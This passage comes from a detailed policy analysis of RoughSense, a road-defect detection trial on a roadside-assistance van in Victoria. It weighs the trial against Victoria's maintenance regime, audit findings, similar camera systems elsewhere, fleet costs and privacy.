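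The data could give only a rough rate of deterioration. If the van tracked 100 cracks and 5 became potholes, the 95% range for the true share would be about 2% to 11%. That rate would apply to late winter and early spring on the roads the van happened to use. Continuing until January adds part of a summer, but the record will still have no autumn and only the end of a winter. If Pan and colleagues are roughly right, each forecast depends on the previous several weeks of weather, and the first two months include very few separate periods of that length.

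### A test of prediction

The partners have published no forecasts. To test whether RoughSense can predict damage, RMIT could choose a date and record the probability that a pothole will form within 60 days at each cracked site that doesn't already have one. It would give the final list to someone outside the project. After the 60 days, inspectors who hadn't seen the list would visit every site.

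The Brier score is one way to measure the accuracy of the forecasts. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if a pothole formed and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Imagine 100 sites, of which 10 develop potholes. A baseline that used past data to give every site a 10% chance would score 0.09. Suppose RMIT gave 20 sites a 40% chance and the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and that potholes formed at 8 of the 20 and 2 of the 80. Its forecasts would score about 0.068, a quarter lower than the baseline. A crew that inspected the 20 high-risk sites would find 8 of the 10 new potholes, compared with an average of 2 if it picked 20 sites at random.

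RoughSense should also have to beat a forecast that uses only the latest picture of each site and ranks the most badly cracked sites first. If it couldn't, the repeated passes would have added nothing to the prediction, even if they tracked the growth of damage accurately. The test would need far more than 10 new potholes, because predicting 8 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate from about 50% to 95%.

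Repairs would complicate the scoring, because once a crew seals a crack that RMIT rated as high-risk, nobody can know whether a pothole would have formed. Leaving out all such sites could remove many of the system's best predictions, since crews may repair the same bad spots that the software flags. RMIT would have to report how many sites it excluded and what it had forecast for them. If a pothole had already formed, the crew could photograph and measure it before filling it, so that the site still counted.

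## Does finding damage earlier lead to earlier repairs in Victoria?

On Victoria's state roads, a pothole that counts as a hazard has a repair deadline, so reporting it earlier should lead to an earlier repair. A fine crack usually has no fixed deadline, and the state's software for planning larger works does not account for individual defects. Earlier detection is therefore most likely to speed up repairs to damage that is already serious, whereas RoughSense's main potential benefit is finding damage before it becomes serious.

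### What the law requires

Until 2001, Australian road authorities generally weren't liable for accidents caused by a simple failure to repair a road. The High Court ended this immunity in *Brodie v Singleton Shire Council*, and Victoria later passed the Road Management Act 2004. The Act divides responsibility for roads among the state, councils and other bodies, and gives each a duty to inspect, maintain and repair its own public roads.

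A road manager can define what this duty means in practice by publishing a road management plan. Besides intervention levels, a plan typically sets how often roads are inspected and how quickly the manager must respond, with stricter rules for busier roads. The state's plan sorts roads into classes by importance, according to *Maintaining State-Controlled Roadways* (2017), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO), which examines public bodies for the state parliament.

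Suppose a council's plan uses Sterling's typical pothole threshold of 300 millimetres wide and 50 millimetres deep, and allows 5 days for repairs on the busiest roads and 50 on the quietest. If RoughSense reported a pothole of that size on a busy road 10 days before the next inspection, the repair could happen about 10 days sooner. On a quiet lane, the council could still wait 50 days after the report. A pothole 200 millimetres wide would be too small to have a deadline on either road. If a record gave no dimensions, somebody would have to measure the pothole to find out whether a deadline applied.

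Response times generally run from when the road manager finds a defect or receives a report of it. If someone sues over an accident, the manager will also find it harder to defend its inaction when its files show that it knew about the hazard. But knowing about a crack or a small pothole below the intervention level wouldn't normally oblige a council to repair it.

Records that stay with RMIT probably don't change a road manager's legal position, because the manager doesn't know about them. If RMIT sent them to a council, the council would need rules on how quickly to check them and which to discard. A feed with many false reports could create work and legal risk without improving the roads, so a cautious council might want to see RoughSense's error rate before accepting its data.

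Responsibility can be split even along a state arterial such as Frankston-Flinders Road. The Victorian Parliamentary Budget Office's *Victorian road network maintenance and repair* (2025) explains that councils manage the service roads and paths beside arterials. The transport department can therefore be responsible for a pothole in the main lanes, and Mornington Peninsula Shire for another a few metres away on a service road. The partners haven't named either authority as a partner or said whether either receives RoughSense's records.

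### How a state road gets repaired

The Department of Transport and Planning relies on contractors for routine maintenance. According to VAGO's *Maintaining State Roads* (2026), tabled on 9 September, four companies hold the main contracts for the state's eight maintenance regions. They must inspect every road at least once a month and record any hazards or other defects.

A pothole that opens at a random time between monthly inspections is there for about 15 days on average before the next inspection. A van that passed twice a week would cut that average to less than two days, provided it detected the pothole on its first pass and somebody sent the record to the contractor.

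Contractors have between one hour and two weeks to repair a hazard, depending on the class of road and the hazard's nature and location. A contractor that can't meet the deadline must make the site safe, for example with warning signs, and finish the repair within another week. VAGO found that, according to the department's hazard register, contractors had dealt with 89% of known hazards on time. But most of the register's entries come from the contractors themselves, and the figure doesn't include hazards that nobody recorded.

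The department's checks show that contractors miss some hazards. In one metropolitan region, it issued 118 notices about road hazards. Of these, 55% concerned hazards the contractor had missed and 12% hazards in the wrong category. These figures don't show what share of all hazards contractors miss, because the department checks only some of their work.

The payment system may contribute to the problem. Contractors receive a fixed payment that covers inspections and hazard repairs, and a variable payment that depends partly on how many defects they repair. They may therefore do extra work for little or no extra money when they find another hazard, although the department can penalise them for failing to identify hazards. Independent records from a passing van could help the department detect these failures.

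Defects that aren't hazards go into a queue. High-priority defects come first, including those that pose a higher risk near intersections and those that have received several independent complaints. Contractors rank the rest by severity, age, location and complaints, then send the department a monthly list of proposed repairs. Only one of the four contractors had given the department its ranking method for review.

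The only time limit for repairing these defects is 1.5 times the average age of defects of the same type. If recorded cracks are 100 days old on average, the limit is 150 days. If repairs slow down and the average rises to 200 days, the limit rises to 300, so the rule becomes looser as the backlog gets worse. The department couldn't show VAGO that it monitors compliance with the rule.

Even the department's own inspectors can only read the contractors' databases, so they can't add a missed defect. Instead, the department emails the contractor and expects it to update its records. VAGO found that nobody was clearly responsible for checking that this happens. A RoughSense record would need a more reliable route, or the days gained by early detection could easily be lost waiting for a contractor to act on an email.

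Larger works, such as resurfacing, go through a separate annual program. A specialist company surveys most state roads every one to two years, and the department's software uses the results to choose the best combination of works for a given budget. Staff also inspect roads and propose sites. In 2025–26, about 80% of the sites in the final program matched the software's choices.

This program is the natural place to act on early cracking, but the software doesn't consider defect records or the cost of past routine repairs. Staff can consider concerns from councils and contractors when making their proposals, so RoughSense's data might influence those proposals indirectly. Even so, a few weeks' warning may make little difference, because in 2017 VAGO reported a gap of nine to 15 months between regional offices' bids for maintenance money and the work.

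### The condition of the roads

The surveys measure five aspects of road condition. This table gives the share of state roads rated poor or very poor on each:

| Measure | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining useful life | 39% | 48% |
| Roughness | 22.4% | 23.7% |
| Rutting | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Cracking | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Texture, which affects tyre grip | 19.5% | 18.4% |

Remaining useful life is an estimate of how many more years a road can carry traffic safely without restrictions, such as a lower speed limit. Roads with less than five years left count as very poor. The share of these roads rose from 26% to 37%, which accounts for more than the whole increase in the table.

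Cracking improved slightly while this structural measure got much worse. One possible reason is that resurfacing covers cracks without strengthening the layers underneath. Whatever the cause, a system that relies mainly on pictures could miss this kind of decline, because a road can look better while its structure weakens.

The Victorian Parliamentary Budget Office counts the Mornington Peninsula as part of metropolitan Melbourne. In the maintenance regions that cover the south and east of the metropolitan area, Metro South Central and Metro Eastern, 29% and 31% of state roads had less than five years of useful life left. If the peninsula is similar, it would already be too late for cheap early treatment on nearly a third of its state roads.

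The department already knows about far more bad road than it repairs. Its standards call for rehabilitation, which rebuilds the structural layers as well as the surface, wherever roughness is very poor. About 10.3% of the network was that rough in 2024, and the department rehabilitated 0.4% of the network in the 2024–25 works season. At that rate, rehabilitating all the very rough roads would take about 26 years, even if no other road got worse.

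Smaller defects are accumulating too. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the total that contractors had recorded rose from about 80,000 to 225,000, while the total they had repaired rose from about 60,000 to 180,000. Contractors added roughly 8,500 records and made 7,000 repairs a month, so the gap grew from about 20,000 to 45,000. One record can cover several defects at the same place, so the number of individual defects is probably higher.

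### The cost of waiting

VAGO states that proactive maintenance reduces long-term costs, and the engineering argument for this is sound. Resurfacing keeps water out of a pavement and can postpone rehabilitation. When a section has failed, the department often uses major patching, which replaces the weak material there. The department considers patching much more expensive per square metre than resurfacing or rehabilitation, because crews have to set up separately at each site.

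The spending figures also suggest that the state does too little renewal. From 2022–23 to 2024–25, it spent an average of 16 cents on renewing its pavements for every dollar of depreciation. Of the $611.7 million it spent on pavements in 2024–25, about 40% went to routine maintenance (including some work on other assets) and about 21% went to rehabilitation.

These figures support the case for spending more on renewal, but they don't show how much an early repair saves. Rehabilitation cost $130.4 million in 2024–25. If that money paid for exactly 0.4% of a 23,000-kilometre network, the price was about $1.4 million per kilometre. Calculating the saving would also require the cost of treating similar roads earlier and how much longer they lasted as a result, but VAGO gives neither figure.

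For cracks and potholes, the answer depends heavily on how many cracks would become potholes if left alone. Sealing a crack saves money on average if

p × e × C > c

where p is the chance that the crack would otherwise become a pothole, e is the share of those potholes that sealing prevents, C is the cost of repairing a pothole and c is the cost of sealing the crack.

The state's extra $352 million for another 250,000 pothole repairs works out at about $1,400 per repair. If, to use invented figures, sealing a crack costs $200 and prevents 80% of the potholes that would otherwise form, it would pay for itself when the crack had more than an 18% chance of becoming a pothole if left unsealed.

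The earlier imaginary forecast for 100 cracked sites put 8 potholes at 20 high-risk sites and 2 at the other 80. Sealing the 20 high-risk sites would cost $4,000 and save about $9,000 in pothole repairs. Sealing all 100 would cost $20,000 and save about $11,200. In this example, early treatment only saves money if the system can predict which cracks will fail, and RMIT hasn't yet shown that RoughSense can.

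The example leaves out later potholes, damage to cars and the longer life of a dry pavement, all of which favour sealing more cracks. It also leaves out the cost of checking false reports. If the department plans to rebuild a road next year, sealing its cracks now may waste money.

### The pothole target and the new government

Premier Ben Carroll's Labor government set the target of 500,000 pothole repairs. Its release, the Premier of Victoria's *Safer Roads And Fixing Potholes Our Priority* (2026), scheduled most of the work for the drier months up to January. Extra money on top of the $1.04 billion road asset management budget for 2026–27 brought the total to about $1.39 billion.

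*100,000 potholes fixed, 400,000 to go* (Macdonald, 2026) reports the latest available count. By 13 October, crews had repaired 100,000 potholes and had 400,000 left. To meet the deadline at the end of January, they would have to repair about 3,600 a day for the remaining 110 days. They had averaged about 960 a day if the count began on 1 July, or about 2,300 if it began with the announcement on 30 August. The government expected work to speed up as the rain eased, but crews would need to work about 60% faster than even the higher of those rates.

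The state's pothole counts are hard to compare with the defect records in the audit. The Premier of Victoria's *Record Roads Blitz To Target Potholes And Graffiti* reports 187,000 pothole repairs under the previous year's program, but contractors' records show only about 120,000 repairs of road defects of all kinds in the 17 months to June 2026. The pothole totals probably count every hole, while one contractor record can cover several. A target based on individual holes also gives crews a reason to concentrate on places with many small holes that are easy to fix.

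Repair quality is also a concern, because about one in eight of the routine jobs that the department inspected from July 2024 to December 2025 was defective and had to be redone. The inspected jobs weren't a random sample, but if the same rate applied to 500,000 pothole repairs, more than 60,000 would need further work.

Labor lost office in the election of 28 November. Xinhua's *Conservative coalition leader sworn in as premier of Australia's Victoria* (2026) describes a historic landslide for the Liberal and National parties, whose leader, Jess Wilson, became premier two days later. Earlier that year, the coalition had promised to spend $5 billion on road maintenance over four years and eliminate one million potholes. The Nationals' plans also included a review of construction standards and maintenance contracts, and a new division of the transport department, Better Roads Victoria, which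 would rebuild the department's engineering expertise and restore planned preventive maintenance.

The amounts are easier to compare as yearly averages:

| Funding | Per year |
|---|---|
| 2026–27 budget before the August announcement | $1.04 billion |
| 2026–27 budget including the extra $352 million | $1.39 billion |
| The department's proposal to slow deterioration | $1.18 billion |
| The coalition's promise | $1.25 billion |
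| The department's estimate for holding pavement condition steady and replacing worn-out assets | More than $3 billion |

The coalition's promise is slightly more than the department requested in its proposal. The department expected that proposal to slow the roads' decline but not stop it. One million potholes over four years would average 250,000 a year, half of Labor's target for 2026–27.

The new government made few decisions about roads in its first week. The Premier of Victoria's *A fresh start for the Victorian Public Service* (2026) named Jason Loos as head of the transport department, but didn't include Better Roads Victoria among its departmental changes. Two days later, the Premier of Victoria's *A new Liberal and Nationals team ready to deliver* (2026) listed Matthew Guy as minister for both transport and local government, which could make it easier to coordinate state and council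 repairs. It listed no roads minister. Deputy Premier Danny O'Brien, who was the coalition's roads spokesman in opposition, acknowledged "an enormous amount of work to do to fix the roads". In these announcements, the government didn't say whether it would keep Labor's January target.

### Information or repair capacity?

RACV argues for better information and more spending on roads. It also insures cars, so it has a financial interest in fewer pothole claims.

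For the 2026 My Country Road survey, RACV and the Australian Automobile Association shortlisted 52 high-risk sections of country road based on traffic volumes and crash history. Respondents chose the most dangerous and could nominate others. They put the Princes Highway West between Colac and Camperdown first, citing its surface, roadside vegetation and a lack of safe places to overtake. James Williams of RACV said the road should be duplicated to freeway standard, which is a much larger job than repairing its surface.

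Colac and Camperdown are in the Barwon South West maintenance region, where 27% of state roads had less than five years of useful life left in 2024. In Loddon Mallee, in the north-west, the figure was 54%. A highway can be in worse condition than the roads around it, so this doesn't contradict the survey. But a state that sent its maintenance money wherever drivers complained most could easily neglect weaker roads elsewhere. That risk is the best argument for objective information, whether from a specialist survey or a patrol van.

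The audit partly supports this argument. In 2017, VAGO found that the road agency didn't base statewide decisions on condition data and repaired the worst roads first. By 2025–26, most of the planned program matched the software's choices, so better data can influence where the money goes. But the department still keeps its information in incompatible systems, and it began moving its pavement data into a central one only in January 2026. Its routine and planned maintenance teams started meeting monthly in February, and the minutes don't record the discussions that the department says took place.

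The department also found incorrect measurements in 21% of the 1,632 contractor defect records it checked in one country region. RoughSense wouldn't fix this unless it could measure defects accurately, and storing its data in another database could fragment the records further.

The argument that repair capacity matters more than earlier detection rests on the size of the backlog. Ben Blain, chair of the council group Regional Cities Victoria, told the Kyabram Free Press, "You simply cannot patch your way out of decades of underinvestment." According to LG News Roundup's *Rural Councils Victoria cautiously welcomes Opposition’s $5 billion roads pledge* (2026), another council group said the coalition's promise fell short of the group's own proposal to raise spending to around $6 billion over four years. Both groups represent councils that would benefit from more road funding. The Whittlesea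 audit also supports the argument, since the state had resolved few of the recorded defects by the time the council's officers checked again.

The department told VAGO that its final list of planned works and the software's ideal list would leave the network in materially the same condition, because the budget limits how much work it can do. The department has an interest in blaming funding, but if it is right, choosing sites better will achieve little at current spending levels.

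More detections can still help a crew with a fixed budget. Suppose a district has 200 defects, 40 of them serious, and a crew can repair 50 a month. If inspectors know about only 100 defects, including 25 serious ones, the crew repairs those 25 and 25 minor ones. If a van finds the other 100, the crew can repair all 40 serious defects and 10 minor ones. The waiting list is then 150 instead of 50 because it includes defects the inspectors had missed, but the road is safer because the crew has repaired 15 more serious defects.

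If the van instead finds only fine cracks, adding 100 of them to the list wouldn't change which 50 defects the crew repairs, provided the order of priority stays the same. Repairing the cracks earlier would require money reserved for preventive work, or a decision to leave some existing defects for longer. Without a breakdown of RoughSense's records by type, it isn't clear which example the trial resembles more closely.

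VAGO made six recommendations, none of them to detect more defects. The department fully accepted four: to define its criteria for choosing planned works, coordinate them better with routine repairs, collect better data on drains, and check more thoroughly that maintenance meets its standards. The other two, which it accepted only in principle, were to publish more meaningful measures of road condition and to track and report its maintenance backlog.

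A van that keeps returning to the same roads could also help meet the recommendation on checking maintenance. The department has no process for tracking whether contractors redo defective work properly or on time, and VAGO warns that a contractor might claim payment twice. Repeated video of a patch could show whether it was still intact a month later. If that led to fewer failed repairs, crews would have more time for other defects without a larger budget. The partners haven't proposed this, and RoughSense would first have to recognise a patch reliably.

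## How does the van compare with other ways of inspecting roads?

Road managers in Victoria already learn about damage from specialist surveys, inspectors and the public. A van with sensors could fill some of the gaps, but it can't measure everything they do. Several other Australian road managers have put cameras on buses, garbage trucks or inspectors' cars. There is therefore plenty of practical experience with systems like RoughSense, but very few evaluations have been published.

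### Surveys, inspectors and the public

A modern survey vehicle typically projects a line of laser light across the lane and photographs it from an angle. The line looks bent where the road dips, and software converts the bend into a depth. The vehicle repeats this every few millimetres along the road to build a three-dimensional record of ruts, potholes and all but the finest cracks.

The transport department surveyed roads using the current method in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and VAGO expected the next results in October 2026. The surveys also cover remaining useful life, which depends on the pavement's strength. Engineers usually estimate strength from how far a pavement bends under a heavy load, and the partners have not described anything in RoughSense that could measure this bending.

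The main weakness of these surveys is the long wait between them. A pothole can form, grow and be patched between two surveys, so neither records it. Ireland's national road agency, TII, found that surveys and manual inspections several years apart delayed the discovery of defects and made deterioration hard to track. It added data from phones and small cameras but kept the specialist surveys. Monash University (2025) similarly proposes using phones in ordinary cars to collect extra data between surveys.

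Inspectors visit roads much more often than the van does. With monthly inspections of 23,000 kilometres of state road, contractors should have covered at least 46,000 kilometres in the two months when the RACV van recorded about 1,000. An inspector can also stop, measure a hole and judge how dangerous its position is. But the inspection records contain many errors. In one country region, the department found problems in 10% of the 1,745 hazard records it checked and 9% of the 9,448 defect records.

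Public reports cost little to collect and can arrive at any time. But drivers mostly report what they can see or feel, so fine cracks and damage on quiet roads tend to go unreported. The reports also create work. In *Council supercharges road safety using AI*, from Noosa Council in Queensland, a council staff member describes more than 1,100 requests in a year about road defects and trees. Every defect required at least one site visit, and the process could take a week.

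| Method | What it records | How often | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist survey | Roughness, ruts, cracks, texture and, in Victoria, remaining useful life | Every one to two years on most state roads | VAGO gives no price for Victoria's surveys | Damage that appears and is patched between surveys |
| Inspectors | Type, size and danger of visible defects | At least monthly on state roads | Part of the contractors' fixed payment, with no separate figure | Some hazards, and gradual changes |
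| Public reports | Damage that people notice | Irregularly | Little to collect, but checking takes staff time | Fine cracks and damage on quiet roads |
| Sensors on working vehicles | Visible defects, plus jolts if the system has a motion sensor | From daily to fortnightly on fixed routes | No reliable figure per kilometre | Structural strength, usually depth, and roads off the route |

### Asset AI in New South Wales

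Asset AI is meant to give many councils the same system. Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, leads it with the public-works engineers' institute IPWEA and the City of Canterbury Bankstown. Rensen's *Machine learning* (2021) describes an earlier trial that IPWEA ran with four councils.

The first phase of Asset AI put sensors on 32 public buses in Sydney. According to Transport Australia's *NSW trials AI in asset maintenance* (2022), the project would combine the sensor data with local weather observations to predict how quickly roads would deteriorate. Asset AI was expected to be available to every council in New South Wales in late 2023.

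The project then moved to two councils, Canterbury-Bankstown in Sydney and Griffith in the country, to test the software on both city and country road networks. Canterbury-Bankstown planned to put the cameras on its street sweepers. The NSW Government, which contributed $2.9 million, said that councils traditionally audit their roads every three to five years and that Asset AI could eventually do so every fortnight. At that stage, the software was due to reach more councils "from 2024", and pothole prediction was still a planned feature.

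Digital NSW's *Asset AI* now says the system can update road conditions every 24 hours and that most councils cover their whole network every two weeks. If a vehicle passes a street once a fortnight, a new pothole there will go unfilmed for a week on average, however often the software updates.

Deloitte, the consulting firm that built the software, says in ITS Australia's *Asset AI® Software Platform for Transport for NSW* that the system had combined more than 70,000 defects into 10,000 tasks, ranked by priority. Grouping about seven records into each task could save maintenance planners a lot of time, but we can't tell from these figures how many of the 70,000 defects were real.

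Buswell (2026) reports in *MidCoast Council using AI and waste trucks to map roads* that by June 2026 the pilot was complete and a second phase had begun. MidCoast Council, which has over 3,600 kilometres of roads, joined by putting cameras on its waste trucks. An IPWEA engineer said the pilot had provided information about savings in road inspections, but the article gives no amounts. Transport for NSW doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of the system's accuracy, savings or predictions.

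Asset AI has therefore survived and grown, but more slowly than planned. Buswell mentions one use that needs no prediction, in which before-and-after pictures served as evidence of how floods in 2025 had damaged the roads. A dated archive of road video can be valuable to a council even if the software that analyses it misses many defects.

### Inspectors' phones and garbage trucks

RoadTek, the Queensland government's road maintenance business, gave the technology to people who were already inspecting roads. Between August 2023 and March 2024, it installed phones behind inspectors' windscreens across the state. Young explains in *Autonomous defect logging* that the phones take pictures at a set rate and send them to the cloud, where software looks for potholes, crocodile cracking, damaged signs and other problems. Inspectors approve or reject the results, and maintenance crews then prioritise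 the approved defects.

This design doesn't make inspections more frequent, because the phone only travels when an inspector does. Its main benefit is that inspectors spend less time outside their vehicles, although Young doesn't report how much less. RoadTek could use the share of detections that inspectors approve to estimate the software's precision, but not its recall.

City of Moreton Bay, a Queensland council north of Brisbane, began putting cameras on its waste trucks in 2019 and now has them on all 14 recycling trucks, which repeat the same routes every fortnight. According to an awards summary from Local Government Managers Australia, the equipment consists of a consumer dashcam, a small computer, a satellite positioning receiver and a 4G modem. The system sends defect records to the council's asset management software.

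The council repaired 12,896 potholes in six months, according to *Pothole repairs powered by AI boost road safety* (Cook, 2026). AI identified 4,547 of them (35%), inspections 6,812 (53%) and customer reports 1,537 (12%). These are the council's own numbers, but they count potholes that crews filled, which is stronger evidence than a count of detections.

After about seven years of use, AI was still finding fewer of the repaired potholes than people. The cameras didn't necessarily miss the other 65%, because a crew may find and fill a pothole during an inspection before the next camera truck passes, and the council's categories don't show how many potholes were found by more than one method. The figures also don't show how much sooner the AI found its share or how many false reports staff had to reject. They do suggest that a well-established camera system can supply a large part of a council's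 repair list without replacing inspections.

Wollongong is one of two coastal councils south of Sydney with similar systems. It previously relied mainly on requests from residents. It tested truck cameras on potholes for 12 weeks in 2023 and on a wider range of defects from July 2024, according to Wave FM's *Tech uses garbage trucks to monitor Wollongong roads* (2025). In the council's tender report, *Tender T1000196 Automated Identification and Reporting of Transport Defects*, Knight expects cameras on recycling trucks to cover 89% of Wollongong's roads every two weeks.

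In nearby Shoalhaven, six trucks can cover 87% of the network in two weeks. GovTech Review's *Shoalhaven City Council uses AI to deliver safer roads to the community* reports that the system detected 2,000 defects a week in its first six months, and that the council fixed a record 10,688 in three months. At that rate, the system would have logged about 26,000 detections in three months, more than twice the number of repairs. The two periods may not match, and trucks that return every fortnight could log the same defect several times. The detections also include graffiti, overhanging branches and cracked footpaths, so they can't be compared with RoughSense's count of 300.

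### Trials in England and Victoria

The West Sussex trial uses an approach similar to RoadTek's. Software detects defects in video from the inspectors' own vehicles, and the inspectors review what it finds. Without the software, they have to stop, photograph each defect and enter the details by hand.

West Sussex County Council plans to measure whether inspectors cover more miles in a shift, make fewer repeat visits, report defects faster and work more safely. Its published list of measures doesn't include how accurate the detections are. The trial will run for several years, and the council had not reported results when it updated its account in October 2026. If the council counts only the miles covered, the system could seem successful even if inspectors who rely on it notice fewer defects.

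Victoria's transport department has also worked with AI and road video. Premier of Victoria's *Putting Tech To The Test On Our Roads* (2021) describes a trial in which software assessed over 160,000 assets, including signs, on more than 4,000 kilometres of arterial road in the north-east. Aloustani and Huynh's *AI-Driven Road Asset Management* (2025) describes the department's later work with the company Fedasen on a system that combines aerial pictures with 360-degree video from the ground. The department presented further work with Fedasen in Ramasubbu, Zarrin and Aloustani's *AI-Driven Road Infrastructure Asset Data Collection* (May 2026).

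These projects mainly aim to fill gaps in the department's records of what is on and beside its roads. Signs and barriers change slowly, so a survey of them can stay useful for years, but a list of potholes is soon out of date. RoughSense would therefore add most by returning often to the same places. The department might be able to reuse some of its existing methods for storing and checking video.

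### A route decided by breakdowns

Garbage trucks visit nearly every house in a council's area on a fixed schedule. They travel slowly, which reduces motion blur, but they rarely use freeways or long stretches of road without houses. Buses pass the same points many times a day but miss most side streets.

A roadside-assistance van uses main roads and local streets and can cross council boundaries, so a single device could collect data for the transport department and several councils. But because the van goes where members break down, the time between visits to any one road can vary widely.

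Irregular visits delay detection even if the average number stays the same. Suppose a truck and a van each pass a road once a fortnight on average. The truck comes exactly every 14 days, so a pothole that opens at a random time waits 7 days on average. If the van's visits are completely random, the average wait is 14 days, because a pothole is more likely to open during a long gap than a short one. The chance that the van doesn't pass for t days is

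P(no visit) = e^(−t/14)

For 28 days, this gives about 14%. The truck would have passed twice in that time.

Breakdowns could also bring the van to damaged roads more often, since a pothole can burst a tyre or bend a wheel. That would help it find dangerous potholes, but if the van came only because of a pothole, RoughSense would record that pothole after it had damaged a car. The extra trips to damaged roads would also make the network look worse than it is. RMIT could check for this bias by comparing callouts for tyre and wheel damage with callouts for flat batteries, which have little to do with the road surface.

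### How many vans would Victoria need?

Covering the 23,000 kilometres of state road in both directions takes at least 46,000 kilometres of driving. The trial recorded about 1,000 kilometres in two months. At that rate, 46 vans could cover the state network once in two months if no van repeated a road.

Real patrols repeat roads constantly. If the vans' driving were spread at random over the network, the share they covered at least once would be

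Share covered = 1 − e^(−D/L)

where D is the total distance the vans record and L is the 46,000 kilometres to be covered. With 46 vans, D equals L and the share is only 63%. Covering 95% would take about 138 vans.

Even this is optimistic, because breakdowns are concentrated on busier roads. About 82% of state roads are in regional Victoria, and roughly three-quarters of those are in the department's two lowest categories. If 80% of the vans' driving is on the busiest 20% of the network, covering 95% of the remaining roads would take about 550 vans.

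The estimates depend heavily on whether the trial's 1,000 kilometres was all of the van's driving or only part of it. If it was only part, and a system that ran all day could record 5,300 kilometres in two months, the estimates would fall by a factor of 5.3.

| Pattern of driving | Vans at 1,000 km each | Vans at 5,300 km each |
|---|---|---|
| No road repeated | 46 | 9 |
| Random, 95% covered | 138 | 26 |
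| 80% of driving on 20% of roads, 95% of the rest covered | About 550 | About 104 |

All these figures are for one pass every two months. Contractors already inspect monthly, and matching that would double the number of vans. Vans would also need to make extra passes to cover freeways with several lanes in each direction, at least for the motion sensor, and to catch defects that the system missed the first time. But a camera can often film both sides of a narrow road in one pass, so video alone might need fewer vans.

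Local roads would add much more. VAGO's *Maintaining the condition of state-managed roads* puts Victoria's whole network at over 200,000 kilometres, and the Victorian Parliamentary Budget Office says councils manage about 60% of it. Covering those roughly 120,000 kilometres in both directions would mean driving 240,000 kilometres, which would take another 240 vans even without repeat passes. Garbage trucks already drive many of these roads every week or fortnight, so they would suit local streets much better. Patrol vans would be more useful on the arterial roads between them.

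### Checking the detections

A bigger fleet would also produce many more records to check. If 46 vans each reported 300 defects in two months, they would produce 13,800 records. Contractors add about 17,000 on state roads in the same time. Many of the vans' records would probably duplicate the contractors' records, but someone would have to identify the duplicates.

If checking a record on a screen took five minutes, the 13,800 records would take 1,150 hours, or about three and a half full-time jobs. If one record in ten also needed an hour-long site visit, that would add 1,380 hours. Software can reduce the work by merging repeat detections and showing the clearest picture of each site. A reviewer also needs to see enough of the surrounding road to tell a pothole from a puddle or a shadow.

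The reviewers' decisions should go back to the developers as training examples. A fleet might pass the same manhole cover hundreds of times, so when a reviewer rejects a detection there, the rejection has to apply to later passes too. But a permanent rejection could hide a real pothole that opens beside the cover a year later.

### Connecting to road managers' software

The systems used by Moreton Bay, RoadTek and West Sussex all send their results to the software that staff already use to manage repairs. RoughSense would need to connect to several repair-management programs to serve the whole peninsula. VAGO found that the department doesn't require its contractors to use compatible software, so a connection that worked in one maintenance region might not work in another.

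Each record would need a location, a picture, the time and the type of defect, preferably with dimensions. It would also need an identification number that stayed the same on later passes. When a crew filled a pothole, the road manager's software would have to report the repair to RoughSense. Otherwise RoughSense couldn't distinguish a new pothole from a failed repair, and could keep reporting a job already finished.

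Data must also get from the vehicle to the office. In iTnews' *Brimbank City Council starts connecting garbage trucks to 5G*, a researcher on a project in Melbourne's west says that when somebody has to collect video from a truck by hand, the information can take up to 48 hours to reach the council's systems. The project sends data from its depth cameras over 5G. A two-day delay matters for a deep pothole on a busy road, but hardly at all for a crack that may take months to worsen. A van could therefore send urgent detections immediately and upload the rest back at the depot.

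### What would it cost?

The partners have not published what RoughSense costs to buy or run. The RMIT grant on the Office of Road Safety's list probably funds the trial, but dividing it by one van or by 300 defects would not indicate the price of a finished product. The $2.9 million for Asset AI is also a contribution to development and can't be converted into a cost per kilometre.

Checking the van's records may cost more than the equipment. Suppose, with invented prices, that a device, its data connection and its software cost $5,000 a year, and that the van records 6,000 kilometres in that time. The equipment then costs 83 cents per kilometre. At the trial's rate of 300 records per 1,000 kilometres, spending five minutes on each record would take 25 hours for every 1,000 kilometres. If staff time costs $60 an hour, checking adds $1.50 per kilometre.

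The cost per kilometre would fall if the van recorded more of its driving or the software merged more of its records. But road managers should care more about the cost of each real defect they didn't already know about. A very cheap pass may find nothing new on a road that a contractor inspected yesterday, while a more expensive pass could be worthwhile on a quiet road between inspections.

### Privacy

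A camera that films the road also films pedestrians, number plates and the fronts of houses. Government News' *AI picks up 2,000 road defects a week for disaster-hit NSW council* raises privacy and possible misuse as concerns about cameras on garbage trucks. Road pictures can easily be put to new uses, as when environmental staff began using data from RoadTek's program to monitor roadkill. That use is harmless, but similar pictures could also show whose car was parked at a particular house.

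A patrol van raises further privacy issues because it goes to people who need help. Its stops can reveal where an RACV member lives or works, and its camera may film the member beside a broken-down car. Removing the member's name from the record wouldn't be enough to protect their privacy if the location data still showed the van stopping at their home.

The track also records the driver's working day, including speed, breaks and time spent on each job. An employer could use it to monitor performance even if the stated purpose was to find potholes. The United Services Union told council workers in *artifical intelligence coming to a council near you* that it had "recently become aware" of Asset AI, which suggests that at least some employees' representatives weren't involved from the start. Employers would find it easier to agree with drivers on who can see the data, and for what purpose,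 before fitting a fleet with cameras.

RoughSense could limit these risks by analysing video inside the van and uploading only a small picture of each defect, with faces and number plates blurred. It could also stop recording while the van is parked at a job and delete the location data near each address. The partners haven't said whether it does any of this. Eco News describes the satellite tracking and video capture but not how long the project keeps the data or who has access to it.

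If RMIT deletes the video and keeps only pictures of reported defects, nobody can search the rest of the footage for potholes that the software missed, or for early signs of a pothole that formed later. A reasonable compromise would be to keep complete, blurred video from a random sample of trips for a fixed period, and to give access only to the people who check the system's accuracy.
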